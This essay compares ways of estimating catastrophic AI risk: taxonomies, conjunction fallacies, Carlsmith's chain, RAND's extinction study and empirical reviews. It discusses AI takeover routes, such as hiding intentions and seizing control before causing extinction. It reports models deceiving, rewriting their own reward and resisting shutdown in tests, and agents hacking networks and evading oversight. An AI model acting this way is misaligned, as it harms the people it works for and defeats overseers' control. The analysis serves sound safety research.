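### Causes that several pathways share

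Hendrycks and colleagues divide AI risks into four categories, each with a different kind of cause. The cause is intentional in malicious use, structural in an AI race (the environment developers work in), accidental in organisational accidents, and internal in rogue AIs (the difficulty of controlling the technology itself). One catastrophe can involve several of these causes.

In one example, a race to develop AI leads a company to spend less on information security. One of its AI systems leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. In another, a race combines with a poor safety culture, and a research team mistakes general improvements in ability for progress on safety. Models improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them, and the company releases one that nobody can control. A ranking of pathways would separate these examples, because the first ends in misuse and the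 second in loss of control. But two people who disagree about which ending is more likely can still agree that racing is dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate these effects but do not estimate how often a race would cause them. Some misuse would happen without any race, for instance if an academic group published a dangerous biology model hoping to speed up medical research. We would need to know how much of each risk depends on the race before concluding that slowing it is the best way to reduce either one.

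Chin looks for common features instead of common causes, and describes six catastrophic risks on the same seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to do harm? |
| Competency | Does the harm come from an AI's abilities or from its failures? |
| Entity | Do humans, AIs or both cause it? |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from many interacting? |
| Linearity | Does it develop step by step or through feedback loops? |
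| Reach | Does it stay with the people involved or spread to outsiders? |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? |

In this scheme, an AI-assisted cyberattack differs from an AI-assisted biological attack only in that AIs could carry out the cyberattack without human help. Both involve people who intend harm, so checking customers' identities might help against both. Gradual loss of control and a war that grows out of an AI race both develop through feedback loops. For these, Chin recommends methods that examine how the parts of a system interact, because there may be no faulty part to find.

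Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The scores are also uncertain. For example, gradual loss of control is listed in the summary table as a direct effect of competent AI, but in the detailed description both the directness and the AI's competence are variable. Risks with similar scores can also need different remedies. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps against a bioweapon but doesn't protect a power station from hackers.

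### When one failure leads to another

A disaster on one pathway can make another pathway more dangerous. Sotala worries that a catastrophe that killed millions would weaken institutions and make it harder to coordinate and plan, so the next out-of-control AI would do more damage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that cyberattacks could make war more likely, and that an arms race could make a later loss of control deadlier by giving AIs weapons. Chin imagines a race that leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. One could reasonably attribute that disaster to misuse, war or even loss of control, but surveys of conditional probabilities are based on the assumption that there is one right answer.

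Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two reasons failures might occur together. In a common-mode failure, the same weakness affects several systems, as when a power grid and a hospital network both rely on the same flawed AI model. In propagation, one failure causes another, as when a power cut shuts down the hospitals. Using different models would make a single flaw less likely to disable both the grid and the hospitals, but the hospitals would still need generators in case the power went out.

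The distinction also affects how to add up expected harm. Suppose that a grid failure would kill 10,000 people and a hospital failure 5,000, and that each has a 1% chance of happening this year. Analysts who study them separately expect 100 and 50 deaths, or 150 in total. Now suppose a shared flaw means that they always happen together. If neither makes the other worse, the expected toll is still 150 (1% of 15,000), though the deaths would all come in the same year. But if the hospitals can't treat people injured during the power cut, and the combined toll rises to 60,000, the expected toll is 600, and the separate studies would have missed three-quarters of it.

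Connections between risks are a reason to study them together, but they do not justify assuming that every risk is connected. Two failures that happen at the same time may be unrelated, and institutions sometimes contain a failure before it spreads.

### Evidence for each step

A map of possible causes and connections does not show that any of them will lead to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence that a failure could begin, that it could spread, that safeguards would not stop it, and that humanity could not recover. They describe six barriers that might fail: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention once harm has begun, and preservation of what people need to survive and rebuild. A pathway can bypass some of these barriers. Someone who uses an obedient AI to design a virus, for example, does not need alignment to fail. The barriers are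 also not independent. If one agency tests models, licenses them and leads the emergency response, a cut to its budget weakens three barriers at once.

Their method gives a mixed verdict on the wars of the desperate AIs:

| Step in the scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AIs do serious harm without instructions | Agents from OpenAI hacked other companies in 2026 with no human attacker behind them |
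| They attack early because they fear rival AIs | An argument about incentives |
| Safeguards fail to stop them in time | The 2026 agents got past one company's safeguards, but were far from able to cause a catastrophe |
| The damage spreads until ten million people have died | Studies of accidents and infrastructure show how local failures spread, but not that they would spread this far |
| Humanity never recovers | None, and the scenario ends with people containing the AIs |

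The first row is much stronger now than when Sotala wrote, but it does not support the second or the last. A critic who calls the scenario science fiction is partly right. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that stories about AI often contain more detail than the evidence supports, but argue that researchers can investigate some of the mechanisms in such stories without accepting the endings. They do not estimate the probability of extinction, and their framework would not produce an estimate without far more data.

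### Which objections survive

A list of 1,725 risks is mostly evidence of what people have written about, and the same worry can appear in dozens of classifications. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the entries they classified to decisions by AI systems and 38% to decisions by humans, but these figures do not mean that AI systems will cause more harm than people. They say that their database does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Saeri and colleagues later asked their panel for those judgements, and its members disagreed. The objection therefore applies to counting entries as evidence, but not to using the list to check what an analysis has left out.

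A related objection, which is correct, is that each scenario has to be plausible by itself, because a hundred impossible ones add nothing to the risk. Someone who assigned just 1% to each of Sotala's 72 combinations without looking at any evidence would arrive at a 72% chance of catastrophe if the combinations were mutually exclusive. A new route to disaster is worth investigating, but people should believe in it only as far as the evidence supports its steps.

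Analysing many risks together could also spread effort too thin. An equal split among the 24 subdomains would give each about 4% of the money, and nobody who ranks one pathway far above the rest should want that. The usual reply is that studying many risks does not require funding them equally. Hendrycks and colleagues want broad measures as well as targeted ones, because they think that ignoring everyday harms lets society drift into danger, but they also say that controlling AI needs a larger share of technical work than the other three sources of risk do. This does not settle how to divide the money, so a funder still needs some kind of ranking, or measures that help with several pathways at once. People as confident as Soares have less to gain from analysing many risks, although they too have reason to study races and weak security, since both can contribute to a misaligned takeover.

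The last objection is that analysing risks together blurs the differences between their remedies. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that some kinds of misuse, such as terrorism and the gradual expansion of surveillance, call for seemingly contradictory approaches. Monitoring people closely may stop an attack, but it also gives a future government the tools to stay in power permanently. An official who studied only terrorism might not notice this conflict, so it is partly an argument for analysing both risks together. The objection still applies to broad categories, however. Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism and mass surveillance together under malicious use, and recommend "carefully targeted surveillance" as one way to reduce it. A single score for malicious use would hide the possibility that this measure lowers the risk of bioterrorism but raises the risk of mass surveillance.

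## Whether detail makes a scenario less credible

Splitting a broad category such as malicious use into specific scenarios would expose conflicts of that kind. But critics of AI takeover stories often object that too many details have to come true, and Sotala tried to answer them by describing many separate routes to catastrophe. Nobody disputes the rule behind the objection, that a specific story is never more probable than the category it belongs to. People disagree about how to use the rule because readers of a good story tend to forget it, while an analyst who applies it carelessly can make almost anything look improbable.

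### Why a detailed story can feel likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

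Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They think people judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how likely it is to be true. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake. Practising physicians also made it in their own field. When they ranked the symptoms a patient might have, an average of 91% judged an unlikely symptom less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one.

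The researchers also tested forecasts for 1983. Some people estimated the chance of an outcome alone, and others the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. These are the average (geometric mean) answers:

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
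| 115 forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| 115 forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

Most of the forecasters were professional analysts attending a congress in Istanbul, and many had used scenarios in their work. Yet their estimate for an invasion and the break in relations together was more than three times their estimate for the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for both together.

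Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students ranked it less likely that a man killed one of his employees than that he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The effect tends to appear when the motive is plausible but not obvious. Takeover stories often include this kind of motive, as when an AI copies itself to other computers so that nobody can switch it off. In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

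The forecasters' answers are inconsistent, but they don't show which group was further from the truth. People who saw only the break in relations may not have thought of Poland, and might have given a higher figure if they had. A detailed scenario can therefore mislead people, but it can also alert them to a possibility they had overlooked. Someone who gives a specific takeover story a 3% chance but takeover in general only 1% has to change one of the numbers, and either could be wrong.

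### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith set out one pathway as a chain of requirements and gave each a probability. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. In April 2021 he gave these figures for the period up to 2070:

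| Step | Chance if the earlier steps hold | Chance that all steps so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
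| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has doubts about the fourth step partly because he expects smaller accidents to give people a warning. He gave the fifth step only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the loss of all human power.

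In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Fairly small changes to the probabilities of the steps can produce such a rise. If the two 40% figures become 60%, the product is 11.6%. At 80% each it is 20.6%, and at 20% each it is 1.3%. Hardly anyone could show that 40% is a better estimate than 60% for either step. When he tried low and high figures for all the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

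### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has also warned against an error in the opposite direction, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which an analyst breaks an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a result that is far too low. Carlsmith discusses several ways he could have made this error.

Steps often share a cause, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give too low an answer. For example, a disaster might require six things to go wrong, in a world that has a 50% chance of being careless about AI. Each thing has a 90% chance of going wrong if the world is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. An analyst who doesn't know which world this is should give 50% for any single step, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because there is a 50% chance that the world is careless, and in that case the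 chance that all six go wrong is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Silver's 2% for Trump's nomination was probably too low for much the same reason.

Carlsmith estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, which in principle avoids this mistake. But to estimate the fifth step properly, he had to imagine a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, and work out what else would probably be true there. He concedes that this is hard to do fully. An analyst who fails to do it will give the later steps probabilities that fit today's world better than the imagined one.

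People may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If an analyst never gives any step more than a 90% chance, ten steps that are bound to happen will get a combined probability of at most about 35%. Adding trivial steps lowers the estimate further, although the event is no less likely.

A chain can also leave out routes that skip a step. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound on existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and says he would add a percentage point or two for cases outside the chain. The estimate does not cover misuse.

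As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. A shorter argument isn't necessarily more reliable. Some events require many things to happen, and a person who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook a few of them. Carlsmith also worried that his whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", a doubt that rearranging the steps could not remove.

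### The same error in reverse

Soares's argument is also a chain, but it ends in survival. In his 2022 post, he raised the obvious objection that he had warned other people about the multiple-stage fallacy, yet was predicting ruin because many separate things had to go right to avoid it.

The example of the careless world also applies when survival requires several things to go right. Suppose six things must go right, each with a 90% chance if humanity is competent and a 10% chance if it isn't, and that competence and incompetence are equally likely. Each thing then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six chances together gives a 1.6% chance of survival, when the correct figure is 27%.

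Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated, so he says a longer list cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks humanity is far from competent. His main example is the COVID pandemic, when the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. Since the pandemic did not prompt a sensible response, he doubts that an early AI accident would.

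This reply answers the objection, but it makes the length of the list much less important. If a competent humanity would survive, Soares can put the chance of ruin above 90% only by giving humanity less than a 10% chance of becoming competent about AGI in time. He says such a rapid improvement is the one thing he already knows of that could defeat his whole argument. A single pandemic is weak evidence for such a confident judgement, especially as governments also helped companies deliver vaccines within a year. Soares could answer that the vaccines arrived after the virus had spread around the world, and that a misaligned superintelligence would not leave people a year to recover.

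His limit on how far a longer list can lower the chance of survival also assumes that competence is very general. In the example, even a competent humanity has a 10% chance of failing at each task, so with 20 tasks instead of six, the chance of survival falls to about 6%, well below the 50% chance that humanity is competent.

Soares's list can also leave out routes to survival. A reader called RAB objected that it ignores an accident that leads to a huge safety effort, or AGI arriving much later than Soares expects. Soares does allow that humanity might avoid the alignment problem, for instance if scientists copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. He is pessimistic about such alternatives, but they set a minimum for the chance of survival, just as routes outside Carlsmith's chain add to the chance of catastrophe.

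### Chains within forks

People often treat Carlsmith's conjunctive model and Soares's disjunctive one as rival descriptions of AI risk. In Carlsmith's, every step in a chain must happen for a catastrophe to follow, while in Soares's, any one of a long list of failures may be enough. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes both as simplifications, because a disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

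AI risk plausibly has this mixed form. Before one project's AI can take over, it must have goals that favour seizing power, its developers must fail to correct them, it must get access to the outside world, and it must be strong enough to win. But many projects may build powerful AI over the years, and a takeover by any one of their systems would be enough for catastrophe. If 20 projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 64%. If the projects were so alike that either all of them caused one or none did, the chance would be 5%. Real projects are probably somewhere in between, because developers copy one another's methods and can learn from one another's accidents.

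On this view, someone can reasonably expect the first AGI project to go well and still think disaster is likely eventually. Limiting the number of projects would also reduce the risk, even if each stayed as dangerous as before.

The same calculation does not apply to Carlsmith's 5%, which already covers every project up to 2070 because his fourth step requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. Readers can also infer very little about how likely a scenario is from the label "conjunctive". If ten necessary steps each have a 99% chance, there is still about a 90% chance that all of them happen.

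### What people miss in a list

An analyst's choice of which branches to include when drawing the forks affects other people's estimates. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe experiments they had published two years earlier, using a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. They asked people to imagine 100 failures and divide them among the branches. The full tree had six named branches and one for all other problems. Some people saw a tree with only three of the named branches, along with a warning that these probably did not cover every possibility.

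Anyone who fully allowed for the missing branches would have moved their share to "other". In every group that saw a shortened tree, less than half of it went there:

| Who answered | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 ordinary people | None | 7.8% | n/a |
| 29 ordinary people | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 ordinary people | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
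| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | n/a |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but still gave "other" less than half the share it should have had. Most of the missing share went to the branches still shown. Among people who weren't mechanics, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the starting system, ignition and mischief were left off the tree. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

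Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed that people assign too little probability to "other" and tested three explanations. Two of them are that causes are hard to think of when nobody has mentioned them, and that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. That trust would be reasonable for a car manual, but much less so for a list of catastrophes that have never happened.

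The original experiments, reprinted in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012), also found that people judged a cause more important when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one, although adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects. Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more probable than a death from "natural causes". But spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

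Wisniewski and co-authors found, however, that unpacking a category into untypical examples lowered its judged probability. Illustrating AI-worsened war with a bizarre story about a malfunctioning weather satellite might therefore make readers less worried about war than giving no example.

These experiments give some reason to distrust the surveys of pathways. Clarke and his co-authors split misaligned AI into three scenarios but gave misuse only one, which may have raised the total for misaligned AI. "Other" came first in their survey, but its estimate may still have been too low because respondents had to think of its contents themselves. Results about cars may not apply to AI, and researchers who study catastrophes for a living may be better at remembering what a list omits, although the mechanics in the experiments were specialists too.

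Someone can make takeover look unlikely by listing everything the AI would have to achieve, or likely by listing every mistake its developers could make. Estimating the risk both ways is an easy test of how much the answer depends on which list is used.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Both methods can fail because the analyst has misunderstood the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

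P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

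One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or someone has miscalculated. Arguments about superintelligence seldom contain difficult calculations, but they have no established theory behind them and nobody has tested their models, so the chance of a flaw is surely far higher than one in a thousand.

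The chance that an argument is misconceived matters most for extreme estimates. A sceptic might list 20 steps to an AI takeover, give each a 50% chance and arrive at about one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the list is misconceived, and a 2% risk of takeover in that case, the total risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Adding ten more steps would make the sceptic's estimate much smaller but barely change the total.

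Carlsmith's estimate is less sensitive. If there is a 30% chance that his six steps are the wrong way to think about the problem, and the risk in that case is 10%, his estimate rises from 5.1% to 6.6%. If the risk in that case is 1%, his estimate falls to 3.9%.

Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong lowers very high estimates, just as it raises very low ones. Suppose that Soares's model implied a 95% chance of ruin, and that the chance would be 30% if the model were wrong. His overall estimate would stay above 90% only if he put the chance of error below about 8%. He says that he has left some room for the whole model being wrong, but adding hurdles to the list doesn't make that less likely. An independent argument for the same conclusion would help more, since two such arguments are less likely to both be flawed than one.

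### What detail is good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought that relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading, but that scenarios could still stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set a bound on its probability. That bound is a minimum. Someone who gives a particular takeover story a 0.5% chance must give takeover as a whole at least 0.5%, but dismissing the story barely limits how high the overall probability could be.

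Breaking an argument into steps shows where its conclusion comes from. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates imply roughly a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070. Of that, 35 percentage points came from the chance that the systems would not be feasible in time, and 31 from the chance that safe ones would not be much harder to build. Only about 8 came from the chance that humanity would stop the damage after it had passed a trillion dollars. Some readers may think that AI progress since then has practically settled the first two steps, which are that the systems will be feasible and that there will be strong incentives to build them. They can set both to 100%, keep the other four figures and get 9.9%. They could not make that correction if Carlsmith had published only his overall estimate of 5%.

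Other researchers can also examine the steps separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that pairs Carlsmith's premises with closely related claims, one of which is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Evidence about that claim is useful even to people who disagree about whether the result would be permanent.

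Adding a detail always makes a scenario less probable, but the detail counts against the pathway only if the pathway requires it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, the AI starts a pandemic. If better laboratory security made that impossible, the story would fail, but an AI could still take over by other means. A reliable way for developers to read an AI's thoughts would be a much more serious problem for the pathway, because an AI that starts out weaker than humanity has to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to win.

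Comparisons between pathways are fairer when each has a similar amount of detail. Yudkowsky and Soares tell takeover as a story with a named villain, while Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment mainly through economic, cultural and political mechanisms. A reader may find takeover more likely because the story is vivid, or less likely because it contains many events that might not happen. An analyst could reduce both effects by describing each pathway in about the same number of steps and separately estimating the likelihood of the routes those steps leave out.

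## What testing a specific scenario can show

People who warn of an AI catastrophe often struggle to describe one. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon admitted that specific scenarios are hard to convey and said he needed to "work on" explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, according to ABC News. A year earlier, Chin had complained that hardly anyone had set out, step by step, how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. Once someone writes a scenario down, others can check whether its physical steps are possible, whether current AI has the abilities it requires, and whether its early predictions come true.

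### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the physical steps in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began as sceptics. Their hypothesis, which one convincing counterexample would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

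The team studied whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or deliberate changes to the climate, but not whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not count.

They concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. They also found that strict safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. According to ABC News, the researchers thought this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. Their finding about survivors is more durable than their finding about safeguards, because a more capable AI might get past a safeguard but would not change how many people the existing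 warheads can kill.

Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report's conclusion, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), is weaker. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle to extinction is again the survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would have to reach isolated communities that had shut themselves off, after most of the people who run its power stations and data centres had died.

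The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but the team concluded that someone could deliberately make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that AI's part in such a plan is unclear, so the finding does not show that AI makes this outcome more likely.

In all three scenarios, they thought an AI would need four things:

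- the goal of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing until it succeeds
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that an AI would need all four to succeed. He also thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to.

### Control instead of killing

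A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies and publicises these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that people can predict that a stronger player will win without predicting that player's moves.

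A reader answered that even a superhuman AI has a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have offered an example of a fourth method. The reader has a point, because part of RAND's reasoning applies even to methods nobody has thought of. Any plan to kill everyone directly has to reach scattered people who know they are in danger and are trying to hide. An unknown method might do that, but the claim that such a method exists needs some support.

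The Observatory's other, more damaging objection is that an AI could take control of humanity first and then cause extinction by any means, over as long as it liked. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI might not need much violence to gain control, since it could manipulate what people believe or pay them to do its work.

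The Rotterdam figure is a poor guide to how much force a takeover would need. It leaves out the other deaths in the invasion, and Germany already had an army in the country. The bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians, but Britain did not surrender. Both examples still support the general argument, because Germany would not have had to kill every Briton to conquer Britain.

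Another of the reader's complaints was that the Observatory had moved the goalposts, since RAND had chosen to study extinction and not loss of control. RAND was entitled to that choice. But taking control first is also a route to extinction, and it makes RAND's list of requirements look different:

| Capability | To kill everyone directly | To take control first |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of extinction | Needed from the start | Not needed, since power is useful for many goals |
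| Control of physical systems | Needed for the attack | Needed, though influence over the people who run them might be enough |
| Persuasion and concealment | Needed until the attack succeeds | Needed until people can no longer resist |
| Working without people | Needed once society collapses | Not needed at first, since people could be made to do the maintenance |

RAND's researchers also concluded that extinction would not be plausible in their scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it. That conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of wanting something else, but only if the AI is limited to RAND's three methods. An AI that already ran the world's industry could cause extinction without planning an attack, like the automated firms in Critch and Russell's production web.

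If RAND's physical estimates are right, today's nuclear arsenals could not kill everyone by themselves. AI-worsened war should therefore rank lower on a list of pathways to extinction than many people would put it. Its rank on a list of catastrophes need not change, because Vermeer expects such a war to be cataclysmic. The study also doesn't rule out extinction through a combination of methods, where each would need to do less than it would alone. The report acknowledges this, and adds that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The study has little bearing on misaligned takeover or gradual disempowerment, since neither has to begin by killing anyone.

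### Evidence about the steps before a takeover

RAND assumed an AI with extraordinary abilities and asked what it could do. Other researchers look for the beginnings of those abilities in existing systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that theorists consider important for a takeover. Some studies tested more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

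Three of the researchers independently scored each assessment on whether the test measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result was likely to hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. If any score was "insufficient", they called the evidence speculative. Otherwise they called it weak when most scores advised caution and strong when most were reasonable. They then repeated the exercise with stricter and more generous scoring:

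| Property | Assessments | Strict scoring | Main result | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but not later use) | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
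| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores it) | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
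| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence and which way it points. It does not mean that loss of control is unlikely, and it is not a basis for a percentage estimate.

Their comments on individual experiments explain the low grades. Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in invented crises where a model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. Many models behaved as though they wanted to survive, but they may have been solving the puzzle they were given or playing a role. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further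 training did not get rid of it. The experiment is good evidence that such behaviour can arise, but we can't use it to estimate how often it would arise in ordinary use.

In the best-designed test, Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that models failed tasks requiring situational awareness. This is evidence against the risk, because an AI that doesn't understand its situation would find it hard to deceive the people watching it. But the review covers only models released by mid-2025. Evidence that AI has an ability usually lasts, but evidence that a model lacks one can go out of date as soon as a better model appears. Evidence about tendencies can go out of date either way, because new training might remove a tendency to deceive or create one.

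Better experiments may not fill all the gaps. To find out whether an AI would really escape and seize power, researchers would have to give it a realistic opportunity, which would be irresponsible if the AI might succeed. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators against demanding the same standard of evidence for every risk. If regulators did, misuse would tend to rank above takeover partly because misuse is easier to test. The drawback of relaxing the standard is that a claim nobody can safely test is also hard to refute. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating in advance which results on the smaller steps would lower their estimates.

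Even strong evidence for all eight properties would not give a probability of takeover. Uuk and colleagues don't combine their eight judgements, because no tested model explains how the properties interact or whether together they would be enough for a takeover. They also leave out what they call passive loss of control, which is close to gradual disempowerment, so the review can't help rank that pathway.

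### Hacking as a test case

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged then-current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at several abilities, including long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems. Recent hacking tests show that one of these abilities can improve quickly.

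In April 2026, an AI model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

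The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The sample was also small. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. More runs would narrow that uncertainty for Zero Energy but would reveal little about other networks.

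The lack of defenders matters most for a takeover, because a misaligned AI would have to stay hidden while it gathered power. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, tested evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, since the two organisations used different targets and conditions.

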